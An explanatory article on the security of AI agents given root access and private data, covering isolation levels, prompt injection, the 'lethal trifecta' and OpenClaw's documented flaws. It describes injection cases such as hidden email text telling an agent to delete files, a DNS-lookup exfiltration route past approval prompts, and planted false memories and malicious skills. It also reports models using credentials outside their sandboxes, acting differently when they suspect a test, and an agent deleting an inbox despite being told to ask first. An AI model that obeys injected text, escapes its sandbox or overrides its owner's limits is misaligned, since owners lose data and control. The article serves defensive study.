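# Security risks of giving AI agents root privileges and private data, and why isolation may fail

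## What broad access means, and what isolation is meant to do

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, to carry out a task over many steps. Many people now run agents on their own computers, where the agents can read personal files and use stored passwords. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent released in November 2025. An agent with that much access can do serious damage if a stranger tricks it or it makes a mistake. The usual remedy is isolation, which means running the agent in a restricted environment or disconnecting the system that needs protecting. How much isolation helps depends on what the agent can still reach.

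### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program on the computer, the runtime, does everything else. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in personal agents of the OpenClaw type. An event arrives, such as a message from the owner or a scheduled reminder. The runtime combines the agent's standing instructions, notes from its memory, descriptions of its tools, the recent conversation and the new request into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request, in a fixed format, to use a particular tool. The runtime executes the request, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its limit on steps.

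The model proposes commands and the runtime executes them, so a command the runtime refuses does not run, whatever the model wrote. A rule in the standing instructions, such as "never delete mail", is much weaker because it is just more text for the model to read, and Pirch and colleagues note that later text can override it. Tool results are added to the same text, so an email the agent has just fetched sits next to the owner's request when the model chooses its next step.

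### One task, three grants

Suppose the owner types "move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week". The agent has to find the clinic's confirmation, write to the clinic and read the reply. It only needs to read a few messages and write to one address, but it may be able to reach much more than that.

| Grant | What the agent could read | What the agent could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One mailbox | Every message, including bank notices, medical letters and password-reset links | Send, forward and delete mail as the owner; take over accounts that reset passwords by email |
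| The user's whole account | Also documents, photos, saved keys and the browser's logged-in sessions | Also act on any site where the owner is logged in, change or delete the owner's files, and run programs |
| Root | Also other people's accounts on the computer, and system files | Also rewrite logs, switch off the firewall and security software, and install software for every user |

Even the smallest grant of access allows more than it appears to. A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system, and whoever holds it can act as its owner. Many messages in a mailbox work as credentials, because many services email the account owner a reset link when anyone requests one, then trust whoever opens it.

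Exposure increases most when an agent gains access to the user's account. Desktop operating systems were developed to protect users from one another much more than from their own programs, and a program generally runs with the rights of the user who starts it. However, macOS asks before a program opens certain folders, and phones separate apps far more strictly. On a laptop with one owner, an agent with access to the owner's account can reach nearly everything private, even without root privileges.

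Root privileges, also called administrator privileges, let an account read, change or delete anything on a computer, including its security settings. On that one-owner laptop, root gives an agent fairly little more to read, but it adds control over whatever would limit the agent or record what it did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several US universities, calls these components by their standard name, the trusted computing base, and says they must resist tampering. An agent with root on the same machine can tamper with much of the trusted computing base. Refusing root therefore protects the firewall, the logs and the other people who use the computer, but does little to protect the owner's own letters and passwords.

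Most of the access in the table has nothing to do with the dentist. The agent has it because of where it runs, which security engineers call ambient authority. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent whose environment holds the keys to a company's cloud storage, so any command the agent runs there can use them. Goel also ran a small test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and five tools, ten runs per condition. Secrets left in the environment leaked in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, they leaked in none, and the agent finished its task every time in both conditions. A test of one model in a made-up scenario provides little evidence of how common such leaks are, but removing the secrets works because an agent cannot leak a key that is not there.

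Removing unneeded access is an application of least privilege, the long-accepted rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. The rule is hard to apply to agents because an app developer knows in advance what the app is for, while an agent's owner gives it new tasks every day in ordinary language. A person or program has to turn "move my appointment" into an exact list of permissions, then revise the list as the task unfolds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as unsolved. Removing access can also make an agent less useful. When Goel took away the command line from an agent that only needed to read and write files, unsafe behavior fell from four runs in ten to none, but completed tasks also fell from seven to six. The obvious alternative is to ask the owner to approve each step, but owners tire of this and start approving steps without much thought.

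### Why a model follows the wrong text

Prompt injection is text placed in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that the agent then follows as an instruction. In the UT Austin lecture *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, an owner asks an assistant to summarize new mail. One message looks like a missed-delivery notice but contains text that the mail program does not display. The hidden text tells the assistant to free up disk space by deleting files. The owner did nothing careless, but the assistant may follow that text instead of only summarizing the email.

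Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterized queries, in which the program sets the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, so the database cannot run that text as a command. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection.

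The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against relying on the comparison with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers had a distinction to enforce. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can label a passage as data or train the model to give it less weight. Both help, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow commands in the passage. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to language itself, which has no grammar that separates commands from content, and concludes that something outside the model has to separate them.

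*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in models that pass instructions and data through the same internal representation with no enforced separation. One reason is that such a representation does not reliably preserve where a piece of text came from. Another is that the same instruction can be phrased in endlessly many ways, and no finite amount of training can certify the model against all of them. The proof rules out reducing attackers' success rate to zero, but it does not establish how low the rate can go, which is an empirical question.

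David C advises designers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", meaning a privileged program that someone without its privileges can manipulate into misusing its access. Designers should assume the worst case, in which the attacker operates the agent's tools directly. David C therefore takes a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the dentist example, an agent reading the clinic's reply could suggest a new time but could not send mail in the owner's name. The owner would have to confirm, which is safer but makes the agent a bit less useful as an assistant.

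### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by reading the private data and sending it out. If any one of the three capabilities is missing, the theft fails, even if the model would obey the attacker.

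An ordinary mailbox has all three. It holds private messages, receives mail from anyone who knows the address, and sends mail. Restricting the appointment agent to "just email" therefore leaves the whole combination in place. With narrower access, the agent could read only the correspondence with the clinic and reply only to the clinic's address. An injected instruction could then expose very little, and only to the clinic.

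Stopping data from leaving is hard because actions that don't look like sending can still transmit it. Loading a picture from a website transmits the picture's address, which can contain stolen text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but its designers had listed a routine network-testing command as harmless. That command first looks up an address, and the lookup could carry a secret out.

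Breaking the trifecta stops only data theft. The fake delivery notice required an agent that read mail and could delete files, but the agent didn't need private data or a way to send data out. Similar instructions are already on the public web. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, April 2026) reported on scans by Google and the security firm Forcepoint, which found pages telling agents to delete everything on the user's machine, and others with complete payment instructions for agents that can spend money. Many of the injections were pranks, and neither company saw a sophisticated campaign, though Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

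The owner can restore deleted files from a backup, provided the agent could not reach the backup too, but the disclosure of stolen data cannot be undone, as the UT Austin lecture points out.

### What a 95% filter is worth

Many products try to catch injected text before the model acts on it. Willison is suspicious of those that advertise a 95% detection rate. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can try many times. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The chance passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt.

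Real attempts are not independent, because many are rewordings of the same trick. A filter that detects the trick will probably stop the twentieth version as well as the first. For a given average success rate, the chance of at least one success is therefore lower than the formula gives.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for the model Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 scenarios, but it did so in only 18. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 12.8% of attempts and in 36 scenarios, compared with the 40 expected under the same assumption. In both cases,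 the successes were concentrated in some scenarios, and no attempt succeeded in the rest.

That is better than the formula predicts but still not reassuring, because attacks that succeeded on 2% of attempts broke nearly half the scenarios. The test did favor the attacker, which had trained on the same scenarios it attacked. According to the card, all of the stronger attacker's successes came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older and more easily fooled model that takes over when a separate safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1.

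Attack success rates vary widely with the setting and the date. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In September's test of screen operation, 2 of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. With the full set of safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 110 browser scenarios, although the attackers had prepared those attacks against an older model and did not adapt them.

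However, an attacker who sees what fails can change the trick, so a 5% chance of success on the first day may be higher a week later. Attempts on different people's agents are also correlated. A message that works on one agent will probably work on every similar agent that reads it, so an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

The similarity of attacks can also mislead the people building defenses. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained copies of a small model on attacks collected by two automated tools, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. The new attacks succeeded in up to 19 tasks against the copy trained on 7,132 attacks, but in only up to 11 against the copy trained on 4,282. The researchers attributed this at least partly to the larger set repeating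 a few tricks in thousands of wordings. The test was small, but the pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters usually miss the most advanced attacks, which read like plausible requests from a colleague. The company recommends designing the system to limit what a successful manipulation can do, which is the purpose of isolation.

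### Levels of isolation

A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The word covers several quite different arrangements.

| Level | What separates the agent | What it still shares with the outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted process | The operating system limits which files and network addresses one program may use | The operating system, and often the user's account |
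| Container | The program gets its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel (the core of the host's operating system), plus any folders and credentials the owner passes in |
| Virtual machine | A complete second operating system runs on simulated hardware | The physical machine and the software that simulates the hardware; often a network connection, shared folders and the clipboard |
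| Separate computer | The agent has its own hardware and disk | The local network, and any online accounts the owner signs in to |
| Air gap | No network connection exists to less trusted networks | People, USB drives, maintenance laptops and software updates |

The levels in lower rows share less, so an escape generally takes a rarer flaw. A kernel bug can let a program out of a container, while leaving a virtual machine usually takes a bug in the simulation software. Root also means something different at each level, so an agent with root inside a virtual machine controls that machine but has no root on the computer underneath. An air gap is the strictest level, but attackers can cross even that, as they did in Iran with the Stuxnet malware.

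None of these levels limits what an agent can do with a credential. If the owner buys a second computer for the agent and signs in to the family mailbox on it, the files on the first computer are safer, but the mailbox is as exposed as before.

Different boundaries also stop different steps of an attack. In another UT Austin example, a programmer asks an agent to review a stranger's code, and a comment in the code tells the agent to upload the programmer's private login key. Restoring the project from a saved checkpoint would not undo the leak. A permission prompt helps if the programmer reads it. A limit on which files the agent can see keeps it from reading the key, and egress control, meaning rules on which outside addresses a system may send data to, blocks the upload. If the comment instead told the agent to wreck the project, the file limit would not help, because the agent needs the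 project files for its work, and neither would egress control. The programmer could, however, restore the files from the checkpoint.

### Keeping attackers out and keeping an agent in

Most of these techniques were designed to protect against threats from outside. A home router, for example, typically blocks connections started from outside the network and allows nearly all connections started from inside. This is sensible when the household runs only programs it trusts. When an agent runs inside the network, the main concern is the outbound connections that the router allows.

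The two jobs also give the opponent different opportunities. An outsider has to find a way in, often knowing little about the system. An agent is already running commands inside, where it can read the configuration and try things repeatedly. Its owner also wants it to exchange data with the outside, because it would be of little use otherwise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of its own sandbox. Every interface the agent can reach must withstand hostile use, much as an operating system must withstand malicious programs.

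An agent's access can extend to services outside its sandbox. Goel describes an agent in a well-confined container that is allowed to trigger a company's automated build system. The build system runs with production passwords and can deploy software, so the agent can do through it what its own container forbids. Such an indirect path runs through something the isolated system is allowed to exchange data with, so it requires no flaw in the container. Anthropic's system card mentions a testing partner that confined Fable 5.1 to a sandbox but let it submit code to a compiler outside. In a few cases, the model read files outside the sandbox.

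An agent can break out of its sandbox without an attacker being involved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. This large improvement came from changing the model while the sandbox stayed weak. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

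## OpenClaw: a personal agent with full use of its owner's computer

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer with the owner's permissions, and its sandbox is off by default. It is free, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and gained a huge following within a few months. That popularity attracted security researchers and thieves, so its weaknesses are unusually well documented.

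### From side project to millions of users

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of the agent in November 2025. It became known as Clawdbot, but Anthropic objected that the name sounded like Claude, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw three days later. *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a chronology of the project's security troubles in the Russian magazine Xakep, reports that Steinberger said he built it in a few weeks by vibe coding, or having an AI write the code from plain-language requests. He did little testing and paid little attention to security.

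On GitHub, the site where developers share code, the project had 247,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) in early March and about 373,000 in May. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reports the project's claim of more than three million users in April. Neither number measures how many agents are running today, since people can star a project without using it and many try such software only once. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a non-profit foundation now looks after the project. Tencent and other Chinese companies have built services on it.

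Early users were delighted with OpenClaw. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a journalist whose assistant handled Gmail, to-do lists, music and the lights at home, all through Telegram. People now also give it ongoing tasks. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) describes an agent that watches a mailbox for suppliers' security notices and messages its owner when one concerns a product the owner runs. Freelancers and small businesses use it to find and research potential customers. Version 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, added shared sessions in which several people can work with one agent.

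### How it works

OpenClaw's runtime, called the Gateway, runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a rented server. It receives messages from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and dozens of other services, so the owner can text the agent from a train and have it work on the computer at home. The language model usually runs on an AI company's servers.

The owner can open a control panel in a web browser to see conversations and change settings. Other devices can join as "nodes", and the Gateway can run commands on them too. The agent has its own browser profile by default. If the owner connects it to their everyday browser instead, it can act on every site where the owner is logged in.

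OpenClaw's guide, *Security*, assumes that each Gateway has one trusted operator. By default, the agent runs commands on the computer without asking for approval, which the developers describe as intentional. An unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores that person until the owner approves.

The developers acknowledge that pairing does not stop prompt injection through emails and web pages, but they close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This is consistent with the guide, which tells owners to assume that the model can be manipulated. But by default, OpenClaw has no sandbox and no approval prompts, so very little stops an injected command.

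### One folder, many accounts

Most of the configuration, memory and skills that OpenClaw keeps between sessions are in one folder in the owner's home directory. The developers advise owners to assume that anything in the folder may be secret.

| What the folder can hold | What a thief could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Credentials for chat apps such as WhatsApp | Read and send messages as the owner |
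| Keys and tokens for AI models and other services | Use those services as the owner, often at the owner's expense |
| The Gateway's own access token | Command the agent, if the thief can reach the Gateway |
| Transcripts of past sessions | Read private messages, file contents and any passwords that the owner pasted in |
| Working files from the sandbox | Read copies of documents that the agent handled |

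A thief who copies the folder often needs no passwords, because services accept a token in place of the password and usually the second login code too. The owner can cancel stolen tokens, but must do so at every connected service.

The guide recommends file permissions that keep out other accounts on the computer, and disk encryption, which protects a laptop stolen while switched off. Neither stops malware that runs under the owner's account. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*, an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency response team, describes a finding by the security firm Hudson Rock that infostealers can take OpenClaw's configuration files and encryption keys from infected machines. Infostealers, a common type of malware that collects saved passwords, were a problem long before agents, but OpenClaw gives them a well-known folder that may also contain months of conversation.

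Version 2.0 added a local store for secrets but does not encrypt it on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a review in The Register. Encryption would help somewhat less than one might expect, because an agent that works unattended has to unlock the store by itself, and malware running as the owner could often do the same.

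### Control panels open to the internet

Soon after OpenClaw became popular, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, looked for OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could open. Xakep reports that he checked a few dozen by hand and found eight with no protection. The owner of one had connected a Signal account and left the link for adding a new device readable. Anyone who opened that link on a phone could have added the phone to the account.

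The Gateway automatically approved connections from its own computer, which made sense while the only user was sitting at that computer. But some owners put the Gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on. If the proxy runs on the same computer, everything it forwards appears to come from that computer. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) relays O'Reilly's explanation that the Gateway therefore treated strangers as local users.

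O'Reilly wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) that an intruder could read every credential the agent used and download months of private messages and attachments. The intruder could also hide messages from the owner or rewrite the agent's replies, because the owner sees only what the Gateway passes on.

Counts of reachable installations vary widely. Mynavi News reported 4,765 on February 12, 2026, from a search of Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses the same month. SecurityScorecard first found 24,034 by searching for the page title, then reached the higher total by searching for the panel's icon. Some of the increase probably came from the better search, though Techzine presents it as growth during the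 investigation.

Many of these installations may still have required a login. SecurityScorecard saw active control panels on 23,505 of them and judged that 12,812 had flaws that could let an attacker take over the host computer. It also linked 549 to earlier breach activity, though OpenClaw may not have caused those breaches.

A 63% figure about OpenClaw deployments seems to have changed meaning as it spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives it as the share of observed deployments that were vulnerable. In April, RBC-Ukraine's *Популярний ШІ може розкрити паролі і листування* gave about 63% as the share running without any login, which would be considerably worse. The second figure may come from a different scan, but the match is suspicious.

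About 45% of the installations SecurityScorecard found were on Alibaba's cloud. Some of those owners may have rented a server to keep the agent off their own computers, which protects the files there. But a rented server often has a public internet address and isn't behind a home router, which normally blocks incoming connections. The agent's chat and email credentials are also on the server.

Sources also disagree about which connections OpenClaw accepted by default. SecurityScorecard said it accepted them from every network. The security firm Oasis, which examined the software the same month, said it accepted only local ones, and the project's July guide gives the same default. If Oasis was right about February too, most of the exposure came from how people installed or configured the software, which would be harder to fix by changing the default.

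### Flaws in the software

Keeping the control panel off the internet helped, but the owner still depended on the Gateway's code, where false assumptions led to four serious flaws. Techzine describes three, which the project fixed on January 29, 2026. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* describes the fourth, which Oasis found in February and named ClawJacked.

| Fixed in | Assumption that failed | What an attacker could gain | Reported by |
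| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 29 release | Clicking a link cannot reveal the Gateway's access token | Full control of the agent, even one that accepted only local connections | Techzine |
| January 29 release | The path to a project folder is only a name | The ability to run commands through the Mac app | Techzine |
| January 29 release | Code in the sandbox cannot change which program a command name refers to | A way out of the container | Techzine |
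| Version 2026.2.25 | A connection from the owner's computer comes from the owner | Full control of the agent through a website that the owner visited | TechRadar |

The ClawJacked flaw affected people who had followed the instructions. Their Gateway accepted connections only from the same computer, but their web browser ran on that computer too, so a script on a malicious page could contact the Gateway and guess passwords until one worked. The victim did not need to install a skill or approve anything. The developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of learning about it.

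Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* covers six more flaws, which the security firm Endor Labs described on February 18, after the project had fixed them. In several cases the software had not checked data at any stage, including data produced by the model. In April the project released emergency fixes for three critical flaws. RBC-Ukraine, citing Ars Technica, reported that the worst could give an attacker administrator rights without any action by the owner. Refusing the agent root at installation would not necessarily have helped, since an attacker could obtain it through this flaw.

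The developers have generally released fixes quickly, but owners have to install them themselves. Most of the installations SecurityScorecard counted in February were running versions older than the January 29 release.

### Malicious skills

A skill is an add-on that contains written instructions and often executable code. Owners can download skills from ClawHub, a public directory. A malicious skill can attack through its code, like any malicious program, or through its instructions, which the agent reads as guidance. On a default installation, either attack can give access to the owner's files and accounts.

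O'Reilly showed in an experiment how easily someone could spread a harmful skill through ClawHub. Researchers at Cisco tested one third-party skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. Real attackers soon used the directory too. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found more than 300 malicious skills in ClawHub and similar repositories.

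The highest numbers come from a company that offers skill audits. ClawSecure's *OpenClaw Security Audit Finds 41% of Skills Have Vulnerabilities*, a press release from March 2026, covers more than 2,890 popular skills. ClawSecure found signs of ClawHavoc, a malware campaign that involved stealing credentials and contacting attacker-controlled servers, in 539 of them, or nearly one in five. Some of these detections could be false alarms, and the 41% in the title covers many kinds of weaknesses, most of them unintentional.

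ClawHub now scans the skills it lists. *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026), ClawHub's report on one listed skill, explains that the scanner inspects a skill's files but does not run the skill. The scanner can therefore miss a skill that downloads its harmful part later. An author can also change a skill after it passes. ClawSecure recorded 661 code changes among the skills it monitors, including some that added suspicious behavior to skills that had been safe. Researchers have separately tested how often live agents obey malicious skills.

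### No internal walls

Zhang and colleagues examined the code that connects the model to the computer. In this type of agent, one part of the program turns the model's output into commands, others load skills or write to memory, and another checks permissions. All of them run with the full rights of the person who started the agent. The researchers conclude that the agent has no internal privilege boundary, so a fault in any part can affect everything the agent can access. Web browsers, by contrast, run a web page's code in a separate process with very few rights, because their designers expect some of it to be hostile.

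The researchers began by describing this lack of internal walls in the design, then measured how well automated tools can find flaws in such code. They collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw, used the earlier 229 to write rules for two standard code scanners, and tested the rules on the later 217.

One scanner caught 47 of the 217 flaws with its usual rules and 145 with the new ones. The other went from 30 to 163. OpenClaw's flaws therefore tend to repeat recognizable mistakes, which makes them somewhat easier to find. But on current code, the new rules produced so many false alarms that people would have to sort through the results by hand. The study doesn't show how many flaws remain, and the total of 446 is high partly because so many people were looking.

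The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed OpenClaw under an OpenAI program and confirmed 24 flaws, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarizes the project's own account. Two were high-severity and none were critical, and the project has fixed all those it considered actionable. Some arose because the software checked permission for one thing and then acted on another. In others, a limit on a request disappeared when the agent passed the work along. The audit also showed that long-running tasks need fresh permission checks, so that access ends as soon as the owner revokes it. These mistakes are easier to make in a program that works for hours than in one that answers a single request.

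### The Moltbook leak

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, was a separate project from OpenClaw and had its own database, though people often confuse the two projects' problems. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026. He used an OpenClaw agent to write the site's code, and many of the agents that posted there also ran on OpenClaw. Within days of the launch, Moltbook's database turned out to be open, which let anyone take control of any agent's account on the site.

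Control of a forum account gives a stranger much less power than control of the owner's computer. The leak still put owners at risk indirectly, because a stranger could use a hijacked account to post instructions that other people's agents would read. Krebs on Security reports that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week. That figure counts accounts on one website, so it is a poor guide to how many OpenClaw installations existed.

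### The argument over access

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, raised the broader objection before OpenClaw existed. Whittaker warned in March 2025 that agents would require root-level access and could compromise end-to-end encryption, according to the OECD's *Signal President Warns of Agentic AI Privacy Risks* (2025). That December, Whittaker and a Signal colleague, Udbhav Tiwari, expanded on this warning in *AI Agent, AI Spy* (2025), a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany.

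End-to-end encryption protects a message between the sender's device and the recipient's, but the app has to decrypt the message to display it. An agent that can read the app's data or the screen gets the plain text without breaking the encryption. The text may then go to the company that runs the model, into the agent's transcripts, or to an attacker who controls the agent. In the Signal case that O'Reilly found, the owner's agent server had made it possible for a stranger to join the conversation, even though the encryption had not failed.

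Tiwari and Whittaker focus mainly on agents that companies build into operating systems, such as Microsoft's Recall, which keeps a detailed record of what a person does on a computer. They argue that such features turn the operating system from a fairly neutral manager of resources into a system that pursues goals and is ultimately controlled by its maker. They want privacy and security by default, enforcement of the relevant laws, and more public testing. They say technically informed protest made Microsoft redesign Recall.

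The complaint about corporate control applies less to OpenClaw, since it is open source and owners choose to install it. The point about encryption still applies fully, and on a desktop computer the agent usually doesn't need root to access the messages. It also affects people who never chose to use an agent, since a friend's Signal messages to an OpenClaw owner may end up in the transcripts without the friend knowing.

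Regulators and security companies have mostly given narrower advice. The Dutch data protection authority warned organizations in February 2026 not to use experimental agents like OpenClaw on systems that handle sensitive data. In March, China restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments promoted businesses built around it. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* recommends running the agent only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data.

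Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (February 19, 2026) warns that the agent has few built-in controls and acts with whatever credentials its owner assigns it. TechPlugged's *OpenClaw security risk is real* quotes Microsoft's advice to treat it as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keep it off standard personal and work computers. Microsoft warns that an attacker could steal credentials or alter the agent's memory, and that an altered memory could affect what the agent does long after the attack. By May, Microsoft was testing an OpenClaw-based product internally, which is consistent with its advice about where to run the agent.

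OpenClaw's makers and many of its users reply that broad access is the point of the product, since an assistant can't sort mail without opening the mailbox. Evie Platform's *Security*, the documentation of a product built on OpenClaw, makes the same point and adds that this access also makes the agent dangerous. On this view, the owner decides how much to connect. The guide offers stricter settings, including read-only agents and agents with no command line. Trend Micro says OpenClaw amplifies the general risks of AI agents but creates no new category of risk.

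Leaving the limits to the owner is reasonable if the owner understands them. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he would not feel comfortable using such an agent without measures like a virtual machine, a separate network and strict firewall rules. He suspected that many people just install it on their laptop. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers warned that the project is too dangerous for anyone who doesn't know how to use a command line. Even expertise doesn't fully protect an owner. An OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of a safety director at Meta, although she had told it to ask first. OpenClaw has millions of users, and most of them probably never change the default settings, so the defaults matter more than the options in the guide.

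### What has changed since

Several defaults are now safer. The Gateway requires a login and refuses connections if the owner hasn't set one up. It no longer treats traffic from an unrecognized proxy as local, which addresses the mistake behind the open panels O'Reilly found. The version 2.0 installer won't complete a network installation that would leave the agent open without a login. A built-in audit command checks for risky settings and can fix some of them.

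The developers have also restricted the tool an agent uses to change its own configuration, so the agent can't use it to switch off approval prompts. This helps against simple manipulation, but an agent with an unrestricted command line could probably edit the settings file directly unless its sandbox prevented it.

The agent still runs commands without approval by default, and the sandbox is still optional. Version 2.0 made installation easier, partly by searching the computer for AI accounts and keys that the owner already has. The new shared sessions let an owner decide who may read or take part, but Help Net Security reports that the developers do not consider these controls a security boundary. Anyone who shares an agent with people they don't fully trust needs a separate Gateway with separate credentials, preferably on another computer. A November 2026 opinion piece, *OpenClaw is creating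 a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026), still describes the agent as both very useful and a major security challenge.

No comparable count from late 2026 seems to exist, so it is unclear whether fewer control panels are open now than in February. The new defaults should have reduced the share of new installations that are open to strangers, but the total could still have risen because the number of users grew after the February scan. Old installations are a particular problem because a safer installer does not protect a server that somebody connected to a few accounts in January and then forgot.

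## Tests that planted false memories and malicious skills in a live agent

OpenClaw reads many of its own files at the start of every session, so an attacker who changes them once can influence the agent for weeks. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) tested this kind of attack on a working OpenClaw agent connected to real services. Without tampering, the agent took harmful actions in 24.6% of tests, averaged over four models. After the researchers tampered with one part of its files, the average rose to between 64% and 74%, depending on the part.

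### The files an agent keeps

The files an agent keeps between sessions are its persistent state. Wang and colleagues divide OpenClaw's persistent state into three parts.

| Part | What it holds | What tampering can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Facts the agent has learned, and the owner's preferences and habits | What the agent takes to be true |
| Identity files | The agent's persona and rules, and a profile of the owner | Whom the agent trusts and which rules it follows |
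| Skills | Written instructions and executable scripts | What runs on the computer |

The agent updates its memory and identity files itself. If the owner mentions a new accountant, the agent can save the address and use it next month without asking. It would use a false address planted in the same file the same way. Ordinary prompt injection often affects only the session in which the agent reads the malicious text, but a planted note continues to affect later sessions until someone removes it.

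### How the test worked

The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to a real Gmail account, the computer's files and the payment service Stripe. They owned all the accounts and kept Stripe in test mode, so no money moved. An automated program sent the agent messages through Telegram. It then checked the outcome from outside, for example by looking for a leaked file in the mailbox meant to receive it.

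The tests covered 12 kinds of harm. Six exposed private data, such as login keys, customer records, a passport scan and psychiatric notes. The other six were actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding customers, sending forged emails in the owner's name and permanently deleting mail.

The researchers tested each model on 88 cases and ran every case five times. Twelve cases had nothing planted, 24 had false memories, 26 had altered identity files and 26 had malicious skills. In a typical case, the researchers first planted the false material in the agent's files, then opened a new session and sent a trigger, a message that led the agent to use it. In 12 of the memory cases, they put the false information only in the conversation, so both steps took place in one session.

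The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the agent refused, asked for confirmation or requested more details. This scoring favors the agent, because a busy owner might have approved the action when asked.

### Results by model

The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Nothing planted | False memory | Altered identity files | Malicious skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
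| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 74.4% | 64.3% | 68.3% |

Opus 4.6 resisted the attacks best in every condition, but its attack success rate still more than tripled whichever part of the agent the researchers tampered with. Some results varied a lot from run to run, so small differences between models mean little, but the increases after tampering were much larger than that variation.

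Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's design rather than in any particular model, so a better model would not fix it. The results support this only partly, because the choice of model mattered a great deal. Planting false memories worked twice as often on Sonnet 4.5 as on Opus 4.6.

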